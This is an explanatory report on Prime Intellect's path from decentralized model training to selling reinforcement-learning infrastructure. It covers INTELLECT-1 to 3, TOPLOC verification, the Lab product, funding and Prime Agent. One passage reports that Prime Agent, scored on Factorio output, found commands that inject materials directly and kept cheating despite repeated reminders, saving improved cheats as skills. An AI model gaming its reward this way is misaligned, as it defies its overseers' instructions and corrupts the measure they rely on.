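INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a smaller model nearly two years older. In a fairer comparison, Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of compute to train, but has less than a sixth of the parameters.

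Nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to DiLoCo without training the same model on the same data in one data center, which Hagemann said a small startup couldn't afford. The technical report calls the scores strong evidence that the method works at 10 billion parameters. They are good evidence that training stays stable at that size, but without the second run they can't show that DiLoCo is as efficient as ordinary training.

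A version tuned to follow instructions scored 49.9 on MMLU, above the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. Some of that gain came from tuning on the outputs of Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained centrally.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

Prime Intellect changed direction in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that reinforcement learning (RL) could make models much better at mathematics and programming. In *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025), Prime Intellect said it had started work on reasoning too.

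RL of this kind needs problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the model tries a math problem 16 times and gets it right four times. The training software compares each attempt with the group's average, then adjusts the weights to make the four correct attempts more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt matches the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

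Most of the work is producing the attempts, and machines working on different problems don't need to communicate with each other. They only have to fetch the latest weights now and then and send back their answers, which are just text. Producing answers also takes far less memory than training. Only a small central group of machines has to update the weights together, and they can all be in one data center. Weisser called the new method perfectly set up for decentralized training, "almost like by coincidence".

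By the time a remote machine has downloaded the weights and written its answers, the central group has already updated the model, so the answers come from an out-of-date version. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, tested this on a model of 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned just as well from answers up to four steps old.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 on May 11, 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, three times as many as INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it about two weeks of further reinforcement learning on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems.

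Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Sending the 62 GB of new weights to the contributors took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, it took another 29 minutes for enough checked answers to come back, and the central machines took about 21 minutes to train the model on them. These steps overlapped, so the central machines rarely waited. The contributors did at least four times as much computing as the central machines.

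The model itself barely improved. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it rose from 66.1 to 67.8. Scores on the 2025 AIME and on a set of hard science questions changed by half a point or less, and the score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The team had also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, but it didn't learn to follow that setting reliably.

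Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which Alibaba had already trained with a great deal of RL, and say that larger gains would probably require better base models or better problems. That explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to a run in a single data center. The run shows that scattered machines can do RL, but it leaves open whether they can make a good model much better.

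### Checking strangers' work

INTELLECT-2 accepted contributors the company didn't know, so the company uses TOPLOC to guard against cheating. A contributor could otherwise save money by running a smaller model, or a less precise copy of the required one, and passing off its answers as the required model's.

As a model generates text, each layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the contributor records the 128 largest numbers from the last layer, and their positions, once every 32 tokens. The software encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes instead of 262 kilobytes. A checker then runs the correct model over the finished text and checks whether the same large numbers appear in the same positions. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model has to generate tokens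 one at a time but can process finished text all at once.

The match can't be exact, because different GPUs round their sums differently. Rounding affects large values much less than small ones, so the method uses only large values and allows small differences. In tests on three models, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false positives. Formal cryptographic proofs would offer a stronger guarantee, but the team estimated that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer.

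Other checks deal with simpler tricks. The software assigns each contributor's problems so nobody can pick the easy ones, and it rejects answers that break off suspiciously early. Anyone who fails a check is removed from the run.

TOPLOC shows that a stranger ran the right model, but the founders' plan also needs somebody to do the checking and update the weights. In INTELLECT-2, machines the company trusted did both, and a central server handed out the work. The team said it planned to replace that server with a peer-to-peer network.

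Two other projects used contributors only to generate data. For Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) in February, they ran DeepSeek-R1 on donated servers and produced two million worked answers that other developers could use to train smaller models. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) added four million more in July and was the most open of all the runs. Contributors supplied 1,253 GPUs in three days, including gaming cards, which were usable because the software could split one large model across several people's machines. The company counts 37 wrongful penalties in the four million answers. People without a GPU could contribute by paying to rent one on the marketplace and donating it to the run.

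### How open, and how large

By the summer of 2025, Prime Intellect had shown that machines with many different owners could train a model together over the internet, and that it could use work from strangers without having to trust them. Hardly anyone had shown either at this scale before. But the group of contributors was small. The INTELLECT-2 paper thanks 18 contributors, at least one of whom seems to be an author, and eight of the 18 are also thanked for INTELLECT-1. Letting anyone join is valuable even if few people do, but rivaling a large company takes more than a few dozen enthusiasts.

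The runs stayed far behind in scale. INTELLECT-1, which used about 6 × 10²² operations, is one of the runs on which Epoch AI based its December 2025 finding of a thousandfold gap. INTELLECT-2 doesn't narrow that gap, because Alibaba had already done the pretraining.

Adding more sites may be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Epoch AI estimates that sending even fewer numbers, with fewer bits for each, would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, trained with 64 times the compute. But going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result. Hagemann had said in February that the method worked well with about 16 workers and needed to reach hundreds or thousands.

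The larger problem is getting enough chips. Epoch AI compares two networks that grew large. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners, who take part because they are paid, own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could train a model larger than any that existed in 2025. Jaghouar and colleagues drew the same comparison in the INTELLECT-1 report. It is the best argument for the protocol, but a run on donated machines can't test whether payment would attract enough chips.

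Decentralized runs have been growing about 20-fold each year, compared with fivefold for the biggest models. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the faster rate can last that long. Better methods would also help large developers. DiLoCo came from Google, and Weisser said that several large labs had contacted his company about training across sites. Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting instead.

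## From shared training runs to selling reinforcement learning infrastructure, mid-2025 to December 2026

Prime Intellect had asked outsiders to contribute GPUs to its earlier training runs. In the summer of 2025, it began asking for reinforcement learning (RL) environments instead, the packaged tasks in which models practise. On August 27, it opened the Environments Hub, a website where people publish them. Prime Intellect's launch post, *Environments Hub* (2025), presents the site as a way for anyone to contribute directly to open-source AGI.

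### What people put on the Hub

An environment consists of tasks, a harness and a rubric. The harness is the software around the model, including any tools it can use, and the rubric scores the model's work. One of the company's sample environments, reverse-text, teaches a model to write text backwards. The tasks are passages to reverse, and the harness is minimal because the model only has to reply. The rubric scores each reply by how closely it matches the correct answer. In the sample run in Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab*, a model with 0.8 billion parameters practices for 100 rounds, making eight attempts at each of 16 passages in every round.

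Environments for real jobs take far more work. One for customer support would need simulated customers, copies of the tools a support agent uses, and a rule for deciding whether the model solved the problem. Startups had begun building such environments and selling them exclusively to a few large labs. Prime Intellect argued that open models would fall further behind if the best environments stayed expensive and private, so it paid bounties for the ones it wanted. It also offered compute and a stipend to people with new ideas.

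More than 30 researchers and companies contributed during a week of private testing. Two months after the launch, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported over 400 environments and tests. By the following February, more than 250 people had made over 1,000 environments, according to Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026). That is far more people than the 18 contributors thanked in the INTELLECT-2 paper, probably because writing an environment takes programming skill but not a server full of H100s. Still, "anyone" overstates how accessible the platform is. In *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), an early user who trained a model on it thought newcomers might find it a bit intimidating. Contributors could earn a bounty or a grant, but the launch post didn't offer them a share in any model.

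### INTELLECT-3 on one cluster

Prime Intellect wanted the bounties to help it build INTELLECT-3. In October 2025, WIRED reported that the company would train this model on hardware in different locations, as it had trained the previous two. The company instead used a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs, in 64 servers joined by fast data center links, and released the model on November 26. The work took two months, including experiments.

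The model has 106 billion parameters, more than three times as many as INTELLECT-2, and uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Prime Intellect started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, pretrained by the Chinese developer Z.ai. It trained this model on worked examples, then used RL on mathematics, programming, science, logic, online research and software engineering. A base model normally hasn't been through RL, whereas the model behind INTELLECT-2 had, so this run was a better test of what the company's methods could add.

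In its release post, *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect claims that the model has the best results for its size in mathematics, programming, science and reasoning, and outperforms many larger models. Scores were still rising when the company released this version, which it had trained on only a small fraction of the Hub's 500 or so tasks. The company published the weights, its training software, its datasets and every environment it used. It couldn't publish Z.ai's pretraining data, so outsiders can repeat Prime Intellect's training but not Z.ai's pretraining.

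The company did not say in the post why it used one cluster, but the model's size may have been part of the reason. At 2 bytes a parameter, INTELLECT-3's weights take up about 212 GB. Sending each update would have taken about 48 minutes at the speed INTELLECT-2's contributors received theirs. The company also wrote that it trained INTELLECT-3 on the same software and infrastructure it was preparing to offer customers, who would mostly use ordinary data centers.

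Training on slightly out-of-date answers, a technique carried over from scattered runs such as INTELLECT-2, also helps inside one building if the tasks are long. One attempt at fixing a program may take many times longer than another, and a system that waits for the slowest attempt leaves most of its GPUs idle. Prime Intellect now treats training on out-of-date answers as the only practical way to train agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) on a large scale.

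### Lab

On February 10, 2026, the company turned this software into a product called Lab. A customer chooses an open model and an environment and describes the run in a short text file, and Prime Intellect manages the GPUs. The first version used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Many customers can therefore share the same base model on the same GPUs, and the company charges per token processed instead of per hour on a reserved cluster. For this kind of training, at least, a startup no longer needs the two-year GPU contract that the founders had complained about.

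Users completed more than 3,000 runs in a few weeks of private testing, and more than 10,000 by Lab's general release in May. At release, Lab offered 14 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team. INTELLECT-3, which customers could train in February, was not among them because it was too big. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers could also adjust all of a model's weights.

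Prime Intellect justifies Lab by arguing that ChatGPT and Claude Code came from companies able to train a model and build a product together, while everyone else had to build on a model they couldn't change. It wrote that if every company had the same tools, the market as a whole would outdo the big labs, as the open web outdid AOL. The comparison is only partly right, because one company runs Lab, whereas nobody owned the web's basic protocols. But Lab's training software is open source, so a customer with enough GPUs and engineers can run it elsewhere.

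### The $130 million round

Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) reported on July 8 that Prime Intellect had raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Radical Ventures led the Series A round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined. The individual investors included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, and the heads of several software companies. That month, edgar.tools summarized a securities filing that listed the offering at $82.5 million. Both figures may be correct, since companies often file before they have collected all the money.

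Prime Intellect reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Annualized revenue is normally a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, which would mean the company was earning a little over $8 million a month. Customers had spent about a twenty-fifth as much, $332,000, in October 2024, although marketplace spending and revenue may not be quite the same measure. The new figure averages about $1,400 a month per customer, but a few companies renting whole clusters could account for most of it.

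It is unclear how much of this money comes from RL. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* lists GPU rentals, managed training, inference (running finished models) and sandboxes (isolated machines where a model can safely run the code it writes), but doesn't break down revenue by service. The company may present itself mainly as a place to train agents but still earn most of its money from renting GPUs, as it did in 2024.

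### Ramp, Zapier and Nvidia

The company's favorite example is Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Ramp has an AI agent that works on spreadsheets, and it used Lab to train Fast Ask, a smaller model with 35 billion parameters, to find answers in spreadsheets for the main agent. Prime Intellect says on its homepage, *Own Your Intelligence*, that Fast Ask is 4 percent more accurate and 27 percent faster than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, who is also an investor in Prime Intellect, said Ramp had trained its own model instead of waiting for a better one from a large lab.

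The result is believable because spreadsheet search is a narrow task with answers that software can check, and RL works best on such tasks. It doesn't show that Ramp could match Opus at anything else. The advantage may also be temporary, since Anthropic had released Opus 5 by August. A customer that wants to stay ahead has to keep retraining, which benefits Prime Intellect because it sells that service.

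Zapier, whose software connects other companies' apps, used Lab to build a test of 600 office tasks called AutomationBench. Nvidia, by then an investor and the main supplier of the chips Prime Intellect rents out, worked with the company on 2,500 business tasks for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, one of Nvidia's open models. Training took about 11 hours on 128 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, or some 1,400 GPU-hours, and raised the model's score on the public part of an AutomationBench test from 34.0 to 57.7 percent. INTELLECT-3's cluster would have used about 740,000 GPU-hours if it ran for the full two months, though on slower chips. A great many companies that could not afford to pretrain a competitive model could afford 1,400 GPU-hours.

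### Prime Agent and the move into inference

In August 2026, Prime Intellect launched Prime Agent, a free, open-source harness for coding and other long tasks. It lets a model write short programs to search its own history, and hand parts of a job to other agents. The agent can also edit its own notes, instructions and skills after seeing what worked. In the launch post, *Prime Agent*, the company reports a score of 95.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar simulated worlds. The score is just above the 95.4 percent listed for human experts, and two other runs scored just below the human figure. All three runs used Claude Opus 5, a closed model.

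Prime Agent's results were more mixed with an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In the company's comparison on nine tests of long tasks, this combination beat Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code on three and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex on two. One of the three wins came on a test where the Opus runs had failed, to the company's surprise. These are respectable scores for a model that anyone can download and that Z.ai hadn't trained to use Prime Agent, but open models were still behind on most of the tests.

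The launch post also describes an agent learning to cheat in its environment. The company let Prime Agent play Factorio, a factory-building game, and scored it on how much it produced. At first the agent learned better factory layouts and saved them as skills. Then it found commands that put materials directly into its machines, used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, and began saving better ways of cheating instead. A Lab customer who writes a careless rubric could also end up paying for an agent that learns to cheat.

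In October, Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) reported in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that Prime Agent had been downloaded more than 300,000 times. Over two weeks, it had coordinated more than 2,000 agents to rewrite its own code in Rust, a faster programming language. The agents worked in over 10,000 of the company's sandboxes and used 200 billion tokens from Prime Inference, the company's service for running models. The rewrite was also a large test of what the company sells. Prime Inference customers can use the same connection to run models they trained in Lab, open models such as GLM, or other providers' models.

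On October 14, Prime Intellect bought Moondream, a startup founded in Seattle that makes AI models for understanding images. Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, reports that it mainly wanted the startup's technology for making models run faster. Moondream's founders, Jay Allen and Vik Korrapati, who both previously worked in Amazon's cloud business, were to lead Prime Intellect's inference work. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, places the purchase in a very crowded market, where companies that run open models for others are looking for ways to stand out. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specializes in AI chips. By this point, Prime Intellect was competing with this kind of company, whose GPUs it had started out listing.

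### From co-owning to owning

An early version of Prime Intellect's homepage had the slogan "Find compute. Train models. Co-own intelligence." By November 2026, the headline was "Own Your Intelligence". Most of the change in the company's language was this shift from co-owning intelligence to owning your own.

Descriptions of Prime Intellect still included collective ownership in early 2025. On March 1, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) described the company as building a peer-to-peer protocol for people to create and share open-source AI together. Founders Fund led the round, with Menlo Ventures and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among the other investors. Prime Intellect's own page about the round is dated February 28, 2025, but by April 2026 it described an "open superintelligence stack" and didn't mention a protocol. The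 page also left out three investors on ChainCatcher's list: Balaji Srinivasan, a former technology chief of Coinbase, Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain network Polygon, and Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute.

The company may have rewritten the page, but confirming that would require a copy from 2025. A rewrite would explain why the page's plans include hosted evaluations, which the company launched a year later, and why "We're scaling every layer of the stack" also appears in the July 2026 announcement. But the company could also have planned ahead and reused the phrase. The shorter list ends with "many others", so it may be incomplete, and ChainCatcher could have taken its description from a separate press statement.

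When Prime Intellect launched Lab in February 2026, it still wanted a future "where AI is open and decentralized", but it now promised customers ownership of their own models. In the Series A announcement, the company didn't mention a protocol, a token or shared ownership.

### What became of the protocol

Prime Intellect began building the protocol but never launched it publicly, and it doesn't seem to have announced a cancellation. In October 2024, it was looking for a "founding protocol engineer", and it later published code. According to the code's documentation, machines called workers run AI jobs, an orchestrator assigns the work, and validators check workers at random. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, handle the economic side.

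The computing half went into use. Nebius, a cloud company that supplies Prime Intellect with GPUs, describes the protocol in *Prime Intellect* as a peer-to-peer network that groups machines of similar speed and location. Prime Intellect used it to have data centers in Europe and the United States produce attempts for RL, then gathered the attempts in one place for training. INTELLECT-2 used much the same method, but with volunteers instead of a commercial supplier. Training across sites therefore continued after the company put INTELLECT-3 on one cluster.

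Evidence for the ownership half is thin. *Prime Intellect's Case for Decentralized AI*, an undated article on a personal research site, describes a trial version on Base, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, with a token meant to carry voting rights and a claim on jointly owned models. Tokens on a trial network normally have no monetary value. blocmates was still calling the protocol the final piece of the plan after INTELLECT-2 came out. But as of June 2026, Prime Intellect's blog index listed no protocol launch, and in November the homepage didn't mention a protocol or a token. The most likely explanation is that the company put the ownership system aside without saying so, though it could still bring it back.

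### A retreat or a cheaper route

People who think Prime Intellect has retreated from its original goals can point to the change in who owns the models. In 2024, the plan was for strangers who helped build a model to share ownership of it. Two years later, the owners are businesses that pay for training, and volunteers who write environments get bounties. The founders also wanted people to build on one another's models, so that "all efforts towards intelligence are cumulative" (Prime Intellect, 2024). But the Series A announcement offers customers a "compounding moat", an advantage that grows and that rivals can't copy. If Ramp keeps Fast Ask to itself, the improvement adds to Ramp's advantage but not to anything the public can use.

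Prime Intellect defends itself by arguing that the economics of AI changed. It says pretraining concentrated the most advanced AI in a handful of labs, and RL breaks up that concentration because ordinary companies can afford it. Nvidia's 11-hour run supports the point about cost. On this reading, the aim was always to stop a few companies from controlling AI, and pooled GPUs and tokens were one way to do it. Prime Intellect found a cheaper way and kept publishing its weights, training software and environments.

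That defense is incomplete because RL needs a pretrained model to start from. INTELLECT-2 was built on an Alibaba model and INTELLECT-3 on one from Z.ai, and Lab's customers choose from models made by other large companies. If those companies stopped publishing weights, people could keep using the models they had downloaded but would have no newer ones to improve. RL gives more people control over the last stage of training, but the few developers who can pay for pretraining still control the first.

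The rise of RL is a good explanation for why Prime Intellect stopped trying to pretrain models on donated GPUs. It explains much less about why the company moved away from shared ownership, since a company can share ownership of a model however it trains it. A simpler reason may be that nobody had found a way to make a share in a freely copied model valuable, while customers were willing to pay for GPUs and training without a token.
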